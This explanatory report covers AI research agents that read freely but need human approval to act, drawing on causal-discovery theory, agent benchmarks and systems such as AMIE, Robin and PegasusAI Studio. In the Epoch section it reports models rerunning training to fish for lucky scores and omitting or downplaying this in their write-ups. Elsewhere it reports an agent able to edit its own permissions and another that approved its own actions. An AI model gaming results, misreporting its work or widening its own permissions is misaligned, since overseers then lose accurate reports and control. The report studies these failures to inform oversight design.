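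Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues (2019), in *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models*, studied typical cases using random causal networks. When each pair of variables had a 50% chance of being linked, perfect observational data left the direction of fewer than four links unknown on average, regardless of the network's size. A network of 110 variables has about 3,000 links. In simulations of that size, one well-chosen experiment determined all the remaining directions in about half of the networks, and two did so in nearly all of them. Sparse networks were harder to resolve fully because they often split into separate pieces, and an experiment on one piece gave no information about the others. Real systems are not random networks, and real data are far from perfect, so these results show only that the worst case may be unusual.

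Ghassami and colleagues tried their method on a published map of the genes that regulate each other in the bacterium *E. coli*. They calculated, without altering any bacteria, that seven experiments on single genes would recover more than 95% of the network. The result relied on the network having a simple, tree-like shape. The method chose all seven experiments after the observational stage and before any of them began, so a scientist could approve them together.

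### Fewer approvals, more experiments

Hauser and Bühlmann's experiments can also be planned in advance, because the binary numbering doesn't depend on any results. But this method requires changing many variables in the same experiment. When each experiment can change only one variable, requesting approval for every experiment in advance can be very wasteful.

*Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) describes an institute in which scientists suggest experiments and technicians carry them out. Each round of discussion takes effort, so the scientists propose experiments in batches. Choo and Shiragur worked out how the total number of experiments depends on the number of rounds.

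Suppose observation has revealed that 1,000 variables are linked in a chain, but not which direction each link points. If no variable in the chain has two causes, all the links point away from a single starting variable. The agent can find that variable in about ten rounds by halving, as with the drug dose earlier. In each round, an experiment on the variable in the middle of the remaining stretch shows which half contains the starting variable. If the agent must choose every experiment before seeing any results, it may have to test a large share of the variables.

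Choo and Shiragur's formula for such a chain is r · n^(1/r), where n is the number of variables and r is the number of rounds, up to about log₂ n. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the middle column below gives only rough sizes. The last column assumes that each round independently has a 90% chance of approval.

| Rounds of approval | Experiments, roughly | Chance that every round goes ahead |
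|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 60 | 81% |
| 3 | 30 | 73% |
| 10 | 20 | 35% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second and third rounds. An agent that asked for approval three times would need only somewhat more experiments than one that asked ten times, and it would be twice as likely to finish. The actual chance of finishing would depend on what each request contained, since a scientist may well refuse a batch of 60 experiments even if she would approve a batch of five.

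These results assume plentiful data. In simulations with 30 variables, Hauser and Bühlmann found that carefully chosen experiments did no better than random ones when each had only 50 samples, but did clearly better with 5,000. A laboratory that can run only small experiments may therefore gain little from an agent's careful choice of experiments, and may need more approvals than it would in theory.

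### Other people's experiments

An agent can learn from experiments by reading, because documents report their results. If another laboratory has already silenced gene A and published what happened to B, the agent can look up the answer without needing approval. Markov equivalence limits what an agent can learn from observational data, and a published experiment overcomes that limit just as a new one would.

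However, the published experiment must answer the same question. In the cell run, other laboratories may well have tested the new lot of serum, but nobody had given the old serum to the March cells. An agent can also misjudge whether a result carries over, for example from one type of cell to another.

If nobody has run the right experiment, the agent can try to estimate its result from observational records. This usually means comparing people or samples that received some treatment with similar ones that did not. Researchers can test this approach by applying it to questions that randomised trials have already answered. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups should not differ systematically in any other way.

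Gordon and Moakler (2022), in *Close Enough?*, made this comparison for 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than most advertisers can see. They checked how well two methods recovered the ads' effects in the experiments. One method grouped users by their estimated chance of seeing an ad and compared those who saw it with those who did not. The other used machine learning to adjust for differences between users who saw the ad and users who did not.

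Neither method was reliable. At three stages on the way to a purchase, the machine-learning method's median estimates of the ads' effect were 83%, 58% and 24%. The grouping method's estimates were two to three times as high, at 173%, 176% and 64%, even though both methods used data from the same campaigns. Gordon and Moakler concluded that they could not reliably estimate a campaign's effect without an experiment.

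Advertising is an especially hard case because Facebook uses complex and changing rules to decide who sees an ad, and even 5,000 facts about a user may not capture those rules. Observational estimates may work better where nobody chose the treatment with the outcome in mind. Still, the study shows that even a very large record may not contain the answer. The results of the 663 experiments were far more useful for measuring the ads' effects than the thousands of facts about each user, and an agent allowed to read those results would not have needed the estimates.

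An agent may lose more by trusting a poor estimate than by waiting for approval. Suppose, in the example where the experiment costs 5, that the agent's reading is right 80% of the time but the agent believes it is right 97% of the time. It then sees no reason to ask for the experiment and gains 30, while a better-calibrated agent would gain 37.2. Removing the approval requirement would not help, because an equally overconfident agent that could act without approval would also skip the experiment and gain 30.

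## What have tests of AI agents shown?

The example in which an experiment costs 5 assumed a fixed accuracy for the agent's reading and assumed that the agent knows which experiment to ask for. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions, mostly in simulated worlds, where they know the right answer and an experiment uses only computing time. No human approves the experiments in these worlds, so the results are direct evidence of what an agent gains from data and from choosing its own experiments, but only indirect evidence of what approval costs.

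### From memory to data

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to find scientific laws, meaning formulas that predict a measured quantity from inputs the experimenter can set. Each model worked under three sets of rules. With memory only, it read a description of the system and had no data. With preset data, it also received the results of four experiments the researchers had picked in advance. With chosen data, it started with no results and requested experiments until it was confident enough in one hypothesis to submit it.

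The memory-only agent is like a question-answering system. The preset data are like four relevant results from other people's papers, except that the agent did not have to find them or judge whether they applied to its case.

Twenty of the laws are classical. Another 24 come from papers published in journals between late April and mid-September 2026, after the models' training data ends. The researchers also made an altered version of every law by changing its formula, for example by giving it a different exponent, while keeping the units consistent. Remembering the literature doesn't help a model with an altered law and may hinder it.

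A run counts as accurate if every prediction on hidden inputs falls within a fixed tolerance. The table shows the share of accurate runs for GPT-6 Astra on the 24 recent laws when it had to find the formula without candidates to choose from.

| | Memory only | Four preset results | Results it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real laws | 23.6% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Altered laws | 0% | 41.7% | 98.6% |

On the real laws, seeing four results chosen by someone else raised Astra's score most of the way from what it achieved from memory to its best. An agent that could read such results but never got an experiment approved would do nearly as well on these laws as one that could experiment freely. On the altered laws, it would fail more than half the time. The simulator also has no measurement noise, so four results are probably more informative there than they would be in a laboratory.

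Relying on memory alone can mislead an agent. In an easier version of the task, the agent sees a formula that combines a law with its altered version and must say which one holds. Without data, Astra's predictions for the classical laws were accurate in 98.3% of runs when the familiar law was true and in none when the altered law was true. With four preset results, its predictions were accurate in every run in both cases.

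### Who gains from choosing

Astra is unusually good at choosing experiments. These are the results for OpenAI's five models on the altered versions of recent laws, again without candidate formulas. To count in the "exact" columns, the submitted formula must also match the true law.

| Model | Accurate, preset data | Accurate, chosen data | Exact, preset data | Exact, chosen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
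| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 98.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1% | 73.6% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.2% | 68.1% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.2% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.6% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 1.4% |

The other four models, from other developers, also predicted less accurately when they chose their own experiments. In total, six of the nine models did worse this way than when they were given four results from someone else.

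Each percentage comes from 72 runs, three for each law. The number of runs in which Astra found the exact formula rose from 7 to 12, while Terra's fell from 6 to 1. Zhao and colleagues warn that small differences are uncertain, but the changes in accurate prediction are far too large to dismiss. The strongest models tend to fit flexible curves that predict well but are not the true law, which is why Astra predicted accurately in 71 runs but found the exact formula in only 12.

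Terra produced an exact formula in only one of 72 runs, but an AI judge gave its explanations in those runs an average score of 0.815 out of 1. A scientist who approved Terra's experiments because it explained itself well could therefore use up a lot of serum without finding an exact formula.

Part of Astra's gain comes from having more data, since it could request as many results as it liked. With eight preset results, 65.3% of its runs on altered laws were accurate, while only 30.6% of its runs with chosen data had succeeded by the eighth result. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent that chose its data, because it had not been told to finish within eight results and runs still in progress counted as unsolved.

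Successful runs on altered laws mostly took between 9 and 64 results, and some of Astra's took more than 256. At the 90% approval rate used earlier, even nine separate requests would all be approved only 39% of the time. But when Astra had both candidate formulas and only had to say which was correct, a single experiment was enough in over 95% of runs. If reading can narrow the possibilities to a few formulas, it may reduce the number of approvals needed by dozens.

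An agent that needs approval still chooses its experiments. If the scientist approves all of them, it gets the same data as a free agent, only later. The gap between preset and chosen data therefore doesn't measure the effect of requiring approval. It is closer to what the agent would lose if she refused every request, and only if the literature contained four suitable results.

To measure how much an agent gains from choosing its own experiments, researchers need to hold the number of experiments fixed. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiscoverPhysics*, using 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance, and in others invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In each round, the agent normally decides where to release test particles and then sees how they move. In the comparison runs, a program picked the starting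 positions at random and the agent only analysed the results.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eleven models tested, did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones. Opus 4.7 kept improving as the number of rounds rose to 16, while GPT-5.5's pass rate levelled off after four. Wiemann and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.5 settling early on one kind of law and then refining its numbers. The open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, so a scientist using one of these models could choose the experiments herself with little loss in performance.

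Even Opus 4.7 solved only half of the worlds in five attempts, and GPT-5.5 solved fewer. Most failures happened because the agents experimented too little. In one case, the force changed over time, and the agent missed this because it measured at too few different times. If needing approval made an agent reluctant to request experiments, such failures would presumably be more common.

An agent can also use a formula to choose its experiments. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed several hypotheses and a program picked the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differed most. The method needed between a fifth and a half as much data as the strongest rival methods, even though its main model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. The language model has a smaller role in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), where it only suggests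 hypotheses. Conventional algorithms then weigh them against the data and choose the experiment with the highest estimated value of information. Methods like these should suit an agent that needs approval, because they require fewer experiments and the scientist could see what each hypothesis predicts before deciding whether to approve an experiment.

### Good and bad controls

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a simulator to find out why agents choose badly, and ran 13 models through 3,802 episodes. Each episode gives the agent a population of cases, an outcome, and a list of variables with meaningless names, so that it cannot guess from memory. The agent must work out which variables affect the outcome directly, and by how much. It spends a fixed budget on data, and experiments use more of it per case than observations.

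Finding direct effects is the difficult part. If a warmer incubator makes the growth medium more acidic, and the acid kills cells, then raising the temperature will kill cells even if temperature has no direct effect on them. To find out whether it has one, a scientist has to change the temperature while holding the acidity constant, which is what Liu and colleagues call a *controlled experiment*.

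A separate test examined whether an agent can interpret such experiments when someone else designed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one set of observations and one experiment for each variable. When the experiments held the other variables fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. When the same amount of data came from experiments that left the other variables free to change, it did so in 9 of 15. It was allowed to collect more data in both conditions, so it could in principle have made up for the missing controls.

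The same model was much worse at designing experiments. In 15 further runs, it could see the whole causal structure and only had to measure the strength of each effect, but it ran no controlled experiments.

Across all the scored episodes, Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of attributed errors to how the agent gathered evidence and the rest to how it interpreted that evidence. Their method raises the first figure because it assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so an agent that never tests a variable cannot be counted as misreading the result. The 14 correct answers out of 15 are better evidence that an agent can interpret good data, although they come from one model.

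Whether this is encouraging or worrying for an agent that reads freely depends on whether the literature contains well-controlled experiments. It also suggests that many of the agent's requests for approval would be for badly designed experiments. A scientist might spot a missing control before the agent spent anything, so approval could improve the research as well as safety. This is a guess, because no human reviewed the experiments in this simulator.

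A larger budget made up for the agent's poor experimental design but did little to improve it. When the researchers multiplied the budget by 125, the agent found exactly the right causes in 78% of episodes, up from 17%. But it ran a controlled experiment only at the largest budget, and then in just 15% of episodes. With a small budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. With the largest budget, it tested every variable, and 81% of its errors came from tests that did not hold the other variables fixed, though there were only 16 errors to classify.

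An agent with four basic statistical tools and the original budget beat an agent without the tools that had 125 times as much to spend. It used the tools to analyse cheap observations, so it needed fewer experiments. This supports letting agents read widely and experiment little, but learning from observation was easier than usual in the simulator. Agents could observe every variable, so no hidden common cause could mislead them. The theoretical limits on observation would be more of an obstacle in a real laboratory.

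Capping how much data the agent could buy at once also helped. Its success rate rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. The best cap was seven cases per purchase, almost exactly the number needed to test one variable adequately. A scientist who approves experiments could impose a similar limit, but she would have to know roughly the right sample size, which the researchers could calculate because they had built the simulator.

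Written instructions had a similar effect. Three models that never ran controlled experiments on their own began to do so when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and succeeded every time. A simple procedure by Liu and colleagues, which screens the variables and then runs one controlled test on each, succeeded in 299 of 300 trials on the standard budget. An agent that asked for the right experiments could therefore easily have completed the task.

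Some agents also reached the right answer without adequate evidence. On one set of 15 cases, the two weakest models had settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causal links, yet named exactly the right causes 13% and 33% of the time. A scientist who judged such an agent only by its answers would overrate its methods.

### Experimenting without reading

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that reverses the compromise. The agents could run any experiment but had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

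Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the gain in the paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A scientist who had to approve each run would at least have known about the repeats before they ran, whereas one who read only the final report would have been misled.

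Access to the right paper was not enough either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score in the test with a method based on part of what it remembered, but it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing an idea is still a bottleneck, even when a model does not have to come up with it.

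*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, which is a different difficulty from the one in Epoch's test. Epoch's test covered one research problem and the case studies covered two, so it is hard to tell which difficulty is more typical. In both, freedom to experiment was not enough to produce good research.

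### Proposing without acting

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to testing agents that read freely but need approval to act, though its purpose was to measure how well models design experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test can search the web, read files and describe the experiment it wants, but it cannot run anything. An automated monitor reviews each description, and a fixed coding agent then carries out the experiment and reports back. The eight tasks come from AI research, and each run gets 40 hours of computing on one chip.

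Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions as the models, and the best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. A score of 2 means that a model matched the best expert's result with half the computing. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So a model that can only read and propose experiments can outperform experts under the same restriction.

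Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the restriction made models perform worse. They let Claude Opus 4.8 write its own code and run its own experiments, without a monitor to review them first. It scored 0.80, against 0.84 when it could only make proposals. The difference is well within the margin of error, as the interval for the ratio between the two scores runs from 0.69 to 1.67. The restriction could therefore have lowered the model's efficiency by about 30% or raised it by two thirds.

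The monitor is a poor substitute for a busy scientist. It rejects proposals that are too vague, specify details of the code, or would reveal the hidden test data, but it does not check whether an experiment is too expensive or might do harm. It also responds automatically, and a rejected proposal uses none of the computing budget. The comparison suggests that an agent may lose little when somebody else carries out its experiments, but it does not show how much the agent would lose if each answer took a day.

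The unrestricted agent did roughly three times as many training runs within the same computing budget, but it scored its work only half as often and was slightly more likely to pursue results that were due to chance. Its model fees were also about half as much, $101 per run against $190, because the restricted version's fees also covered the coding agent and the monitor. Where experiments use up cells instead of computing time, the extra runs could easily outweigh that saving.

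Approval would matter less if the agent could predict the results of its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Recent models have closed about half of the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score won't change and the best that random variation allows. They are worse at judging whether a result is meaningful. The best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

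These tasks also give the model a clear score after each attempt, which few laboratories can offer. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Without the scoring method, the models had to build their own tests, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

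An agent that can read freely can also keep working while it waits for an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that could not sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature much more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%.

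## How has the design worked in clinics, laboratories and scientific computing?

In those tests, either nobody had to approve the agent's experiments or a program answered at once, but working systems have to wait for people. Researchers have built such systems for medical consultations, drug research and shared scientific computers. The step that needs a person varies: telling a patient what is wrong, running an experiment on cells, or sending jobs to the shared computers.

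### A medical interview without the advice

AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, interviews patients by text and works out what may be wrong with them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE. It can ask the patient any question, but it may not give individual medical advice, which includes any diagnosis or recommendation fitted to the patient, even a recommendation to have a test. After the conversation, a physician reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

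AMIE starts by taking a general history of the patient's complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family. Once it has enough for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions meant to tell them apart and revises the list as the patient answers. It then summarises what the patient has said and lets them correct the summary. A printed questionnaire could collect the general history, but it couldn't ask the later questions, because each depends on the previous answers.

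Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. Vedadi and colleagues therefore used a second model, in addition to an instruction, to check every reply before the patient sees it. The second model has up to three attempts to remove any advice.

After the interview, AMIE drafts a message to the patient and writes a note in the standard medical format, which covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

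The study used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 members and worked under the same ban on giving advice as AMIE. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others graded the results.

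| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses against the known answers. Graded the same way, AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, not much more than the human groups' 33% and 34%.

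The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and usually tell the patient what they think, and nobody had trained them to withhold their opinions. One told a patient that she would order blood work without waiting for the reviewer's approval. The scores are therefore better evidence that AMIE can work well under an approval requirement than that it is a better clinician.

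Graders also could not always tell what counted as advice. They found no case in which AMIE had definitely given any, but they were unsure about remarks such as a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Three people who had labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed 80% of the time.

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as physicians had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. That is a useful saving, but the estimate is rough because it compares two separate studies. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes, which physicians said took considerable effort to read and edit.

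The study had no group in which AMIE advised patients directly, but the graders compared AMIE's notes before and after the physicians edited them. The edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 20% of cases. AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so they had more room to get worse. The reviewers and graders may also have disagreed about what a note is for, since some edits were about billing or brevity.

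The physicians' edits improved the follow-up recommendations and consistently corrected details that AMIE had got wrong or made up. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician can find such a mistake by checking the note against the transcript, but she cannot find a symptom that AMIE never asked about. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups.

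AMIE has since been tested with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), where it interviewed people with urgent complaints at a primary care clinic. Google Research says it partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and that the interviews were meant to gather information before the visit. A human supervisor monitored the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

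Unlike in the simulated study, AMIE offered possible diagnoses to patients itself, and the supervisor could interrupt but did not have to approve anything. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the supervisor was closer to an observer than an approver. This arrangement also requires somebody to be present throughout, which delayed review was meant to avoid. A nationwide randomised study is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, but so far the evidence for delayed review comes from simulated consultations with actors.

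### Robin and the eye cells

Robin, the system that proposed ripasudil for an eye disease, combined agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. People did all the laboratory work, which Robin could not do itself. The system is described in *Robin* by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for research.

The disease was dry macular degeneration, a gradual loss of central vision with few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to it, with a laboratory test for each. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye that keeps the eye healthy by swallowing debris. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more.

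It then reviewed about 400 papers, listed 30 existing drugs and wrote a report on each, including reasons the drug might not work. The language model ranked these too. FutureHouse had based the model's instructions on comparisons by human experts, and on average about seven of the model's top ten choices were also in the experts' top ten.

Three rounds of experiments followed:

1. People tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because those were available. The best candidate was Y-27632, a research compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
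2. Robin suggested finding out which genes the compound affects. People treated more cells and sequenced their RNA. The analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
3. Robin proposed new drugs in light of the first results, and people tested ten of them. Ripasudil came out on top. It also blocks ROCK, and Japan has approved it for glaucoma, another eye disease.

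Much of Robin's result came from reading, before the first experiment. Its case for Y-27632 drew on a single paper, which reported that the compound helped sluggish cells from human donors to swallow more. If nobody had agreed to run experiments, Robin would still have had the mechanism, a way to test it and a list of five drugs that included a good one. But there would have been no evidence of which one was good, and so less reason to look for others that block the same enzyme.

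Later scrutiny reduced the reported effect. In the 2025 preprint, Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. *Nature* published a revised version in May 2026. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a report on that version, gives 1.89-fold for the agent and still 1.75-fold for the human, so the agent's original figure was probably about four times too high.

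The approval requirement did not prevent this mistake, because it applied to experiments and the mistake was in the analysis, which changes nothing outside the agent. A person exposed the mistake by redoing the work. Ghareeb and colleagues knew that the agent's analyses vary from run to run, and Robin can combine ten of them into a consensus. They also acknowledge that the agent needs instructions from experts to give reliable results.

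It is also not certain that ripasudil is better than Y-27632. The team took concentrations from earlier papers and used the highest where these differed, so the cells got five times as much ripasudil as Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer exposure.

People also disagreed about whether the idea was new. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran mentions earlier work that proposed ROCK blockers for macular degeneration and quotes Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. The preprint says others had suggested them for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. Robin's hypothesis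 was a short step from published findings, which is roughly what one would expect from a system whose main advantage is that it reads a lot.

In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse says the published version includes tests on cells taken more directly from human tissue. It also describes a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Nobody has tested either drug on patients with the disease, and Nature Asia notes that preclinical tests and clinical trials would still be needed.

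People chose how many candidates to test, turned Robin's outlines into usable lab protocols, replaced the test material, prepared the sequencing data and told Robin which kind of analysis to run, although FutureHouse describes the intellectual work as entirely the AI's. Robin was also less free than the agent in the cell run. It used its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the developers eventually rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. Ghareeb and colleagues do not report how long people spent reviewing Robin's suggestions or how many they rejected for reasons other than rank.

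### PegasusAI Studio and the submit button

Large scientific computations often run as *workflows*, chains of computing steps that software distributes over many shared machines. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where scientists can have coding agents write, run and repair such workflows. The website is built on the established programs Pegasus, which plans workflows, and HTCondor, which assigns the jobs to machines.

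The agent may read documentation, logs and the records of every job without asking. Earlier versions of these agents saw little more than the text a program prints as it runs, which often didn't show why a job had failed. When an agent was updating an old weather-radar workflow, it found three separate faults in the fuller records that the printed text hadn't shown. Once those were fixed, all 86 jobs succeeded. Unlike a question-answering system, the agent also doesn't depend on a user's description of what went wrong, because it can read the records directly.

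The default approval rules are more detailed than a division between reading and writing:

| What the agent wants to do | Does it have to ask? |
|---|---|
| Read logs, job records or documentation | No |
| Edit files in the user's workflow and data folders | No |
| Write anywhere else in the user's files | Yes |
| Submit a workflow to run | Yes, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands |

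Thareja and colleagues worked out the last three rows after using the system. They let the agent edit project files freely, but found that it should always ask for approval before writing elsewhere, because otherwise it could change its own permissions by editing its settings. Magentic-UI's developers had seen something similar when their unprotected agent approved its own actions.

They also ensured that switching off the other confirmations does not switch off confirmation of submissions. The agent has no account of its own, so a workflow it submits runs under the user's name and appears in the facility's records as hers. The workflow may also use up computing time that the facility has allotted to her, on machines that other scientists need. A bad edit to a project file, by contrast, does little harm until somebody runs the workflow.

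Thareja and colleagues summarise their policy as "Autonomy must follow evidence". They might eventually let an agent resubmit a workflow by itself after a repair, but only if records show that it can do so reliably without correction. Studio records each failed run, whether the user asked the agent for help, and how the next run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When Thareja and colleagues wrote the paper, they had no answers to evaluate.

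In one detailed case, a workflow to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images failed twice. The agent read the logs and found that three of the four software packages it needed were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them, dealt with three further problems, tested each package and resubmitted the workflow. The third run finished all 55 jobs in 8 minutes 34 seconds, less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed only two messages.

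The builders chose the cases, and most users so far have been developers and collaborators who already knew Pegasus. Nobody has measured whether the agents save effort, how often users refuse a submission or how long an agent waits for an answer. A companion study, *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), does not measure these either, because its trials end when Pegasus accepts a workflow plan, before any workflow is submitted.

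### How long the agent waits

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Robin | PegasusAI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person decides | Once per patient, after the interview | Once per round of experiments | At every submission, and at some file changes |
| What the person sees | Note, transcript and draft message | Ranked drugs, with a report on each | The proposed action, with the logs and a live diagram of the run available |
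| Time the decision takes | About 60% of a full consultation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time the approved step takes | Not part of the study | Over a week for a drug test, including growing the cells | 6 to 54 minutes in three timed cases |

Approval delays probably slowed Robin the least. The cells had to grow until they covered the dish and then mature for seven days before anyone could add a drug, so a scientist who spent a day reading the reports would have added relatively little time, and she could have read them while the cells grew. A person also had to do the laboratory work, so removing the approval requirement would not have made Robin faster unless a robot did that work instead.

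In Studio, waiting for a person can easily take longer than the run itself. A workflow that analysed brain recordings ran in under six minutes, so a user who went to lunch could have kept the agent waiting ten times as long. That workflow also took four runs to succeed, each requiring another submission. Studio reduces wasted requests by checking for some common faults before submitting anything, but these checks did not catch the missing packages in the black hole workflow, which were discovered only when the jobs were launched.

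AMIE needs a physician's approval to send a message. Sending it takes no time, so nearly all the delay comes from the review. The 40% saving is in physicians' working time and does not include the patient's wait for the physician to open the case. Actors played the patients, so the study could not show how that wait might affect someone who is ill. If the plan includes a blood test, the result arrives after AMIE's part is over, and someone else has to decide what to ask next.

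Robin's three rounds are close to what Choo and Shiragur's formula would recommend, because each batch contains several experiments and the later batches depend on earlier results. The people running the experiments decided on fifteen candidate treatments in two sittings. Studio's agents, in contrast, usually cannot plan several submissions ahead, because they learn what to repair next only when a run fails.

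In the earlier calculations, a person approves 90% of requests and refuses the rest. Physicians approved a similar share of AMIE's messages, 93.3%, but they often edited a message before sending it, and they saw no clinically significant reason to edit in only 55% of cases. Robin's team also changed what was proposed, running the suggested test with different material. A person who can amend a proposal has less need to refuse it, so an agent may lose fewer experiments than calculated, although the experiments that go ahead may differ slightly from the ones it requested.

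## Can reading change the thing that is read?

Robin reviewed more than 500 papers before anyone ran an experiment, and PegasusAI Studio's agents can open any log or job record without asking. Both systems assume that reading doesn't change what is read. The web has long had a rule based on the same assumption, so that search engines can fetch pages without human supervision.

### What counts as a safe request

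To use a website, a program sends the site's server a request that begins with a word called the *method*. The program uses GET to request a copy of a page or file, POST to send data for the server to process, such as an order form, and DELETE to request that the server remove something.

*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standard for these requests, defines a method as *safe* if it is essentially read-only. The program sending the request does not ask for or expect any change on the server, and reasonable use should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. GET is safe, while POST and DELETE are not.

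This definition depends on what the program asks for, so a safe request can still have other effects. Most servers log every request, and a request is still safe if the log fills up and the server fails. Following an advertisement is also safe, though it often charges the advertiser. The IETF does not hold the program accountable for these effects because the program did not request them, but the advertiser still pays for a visit from somebody's agent.

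The standard also recommends that software tell users about an unsafe action before requesting it, which is close to asking for approval. A builder could therefore let an agent send GET requests freely but have it ask before sending a POST.

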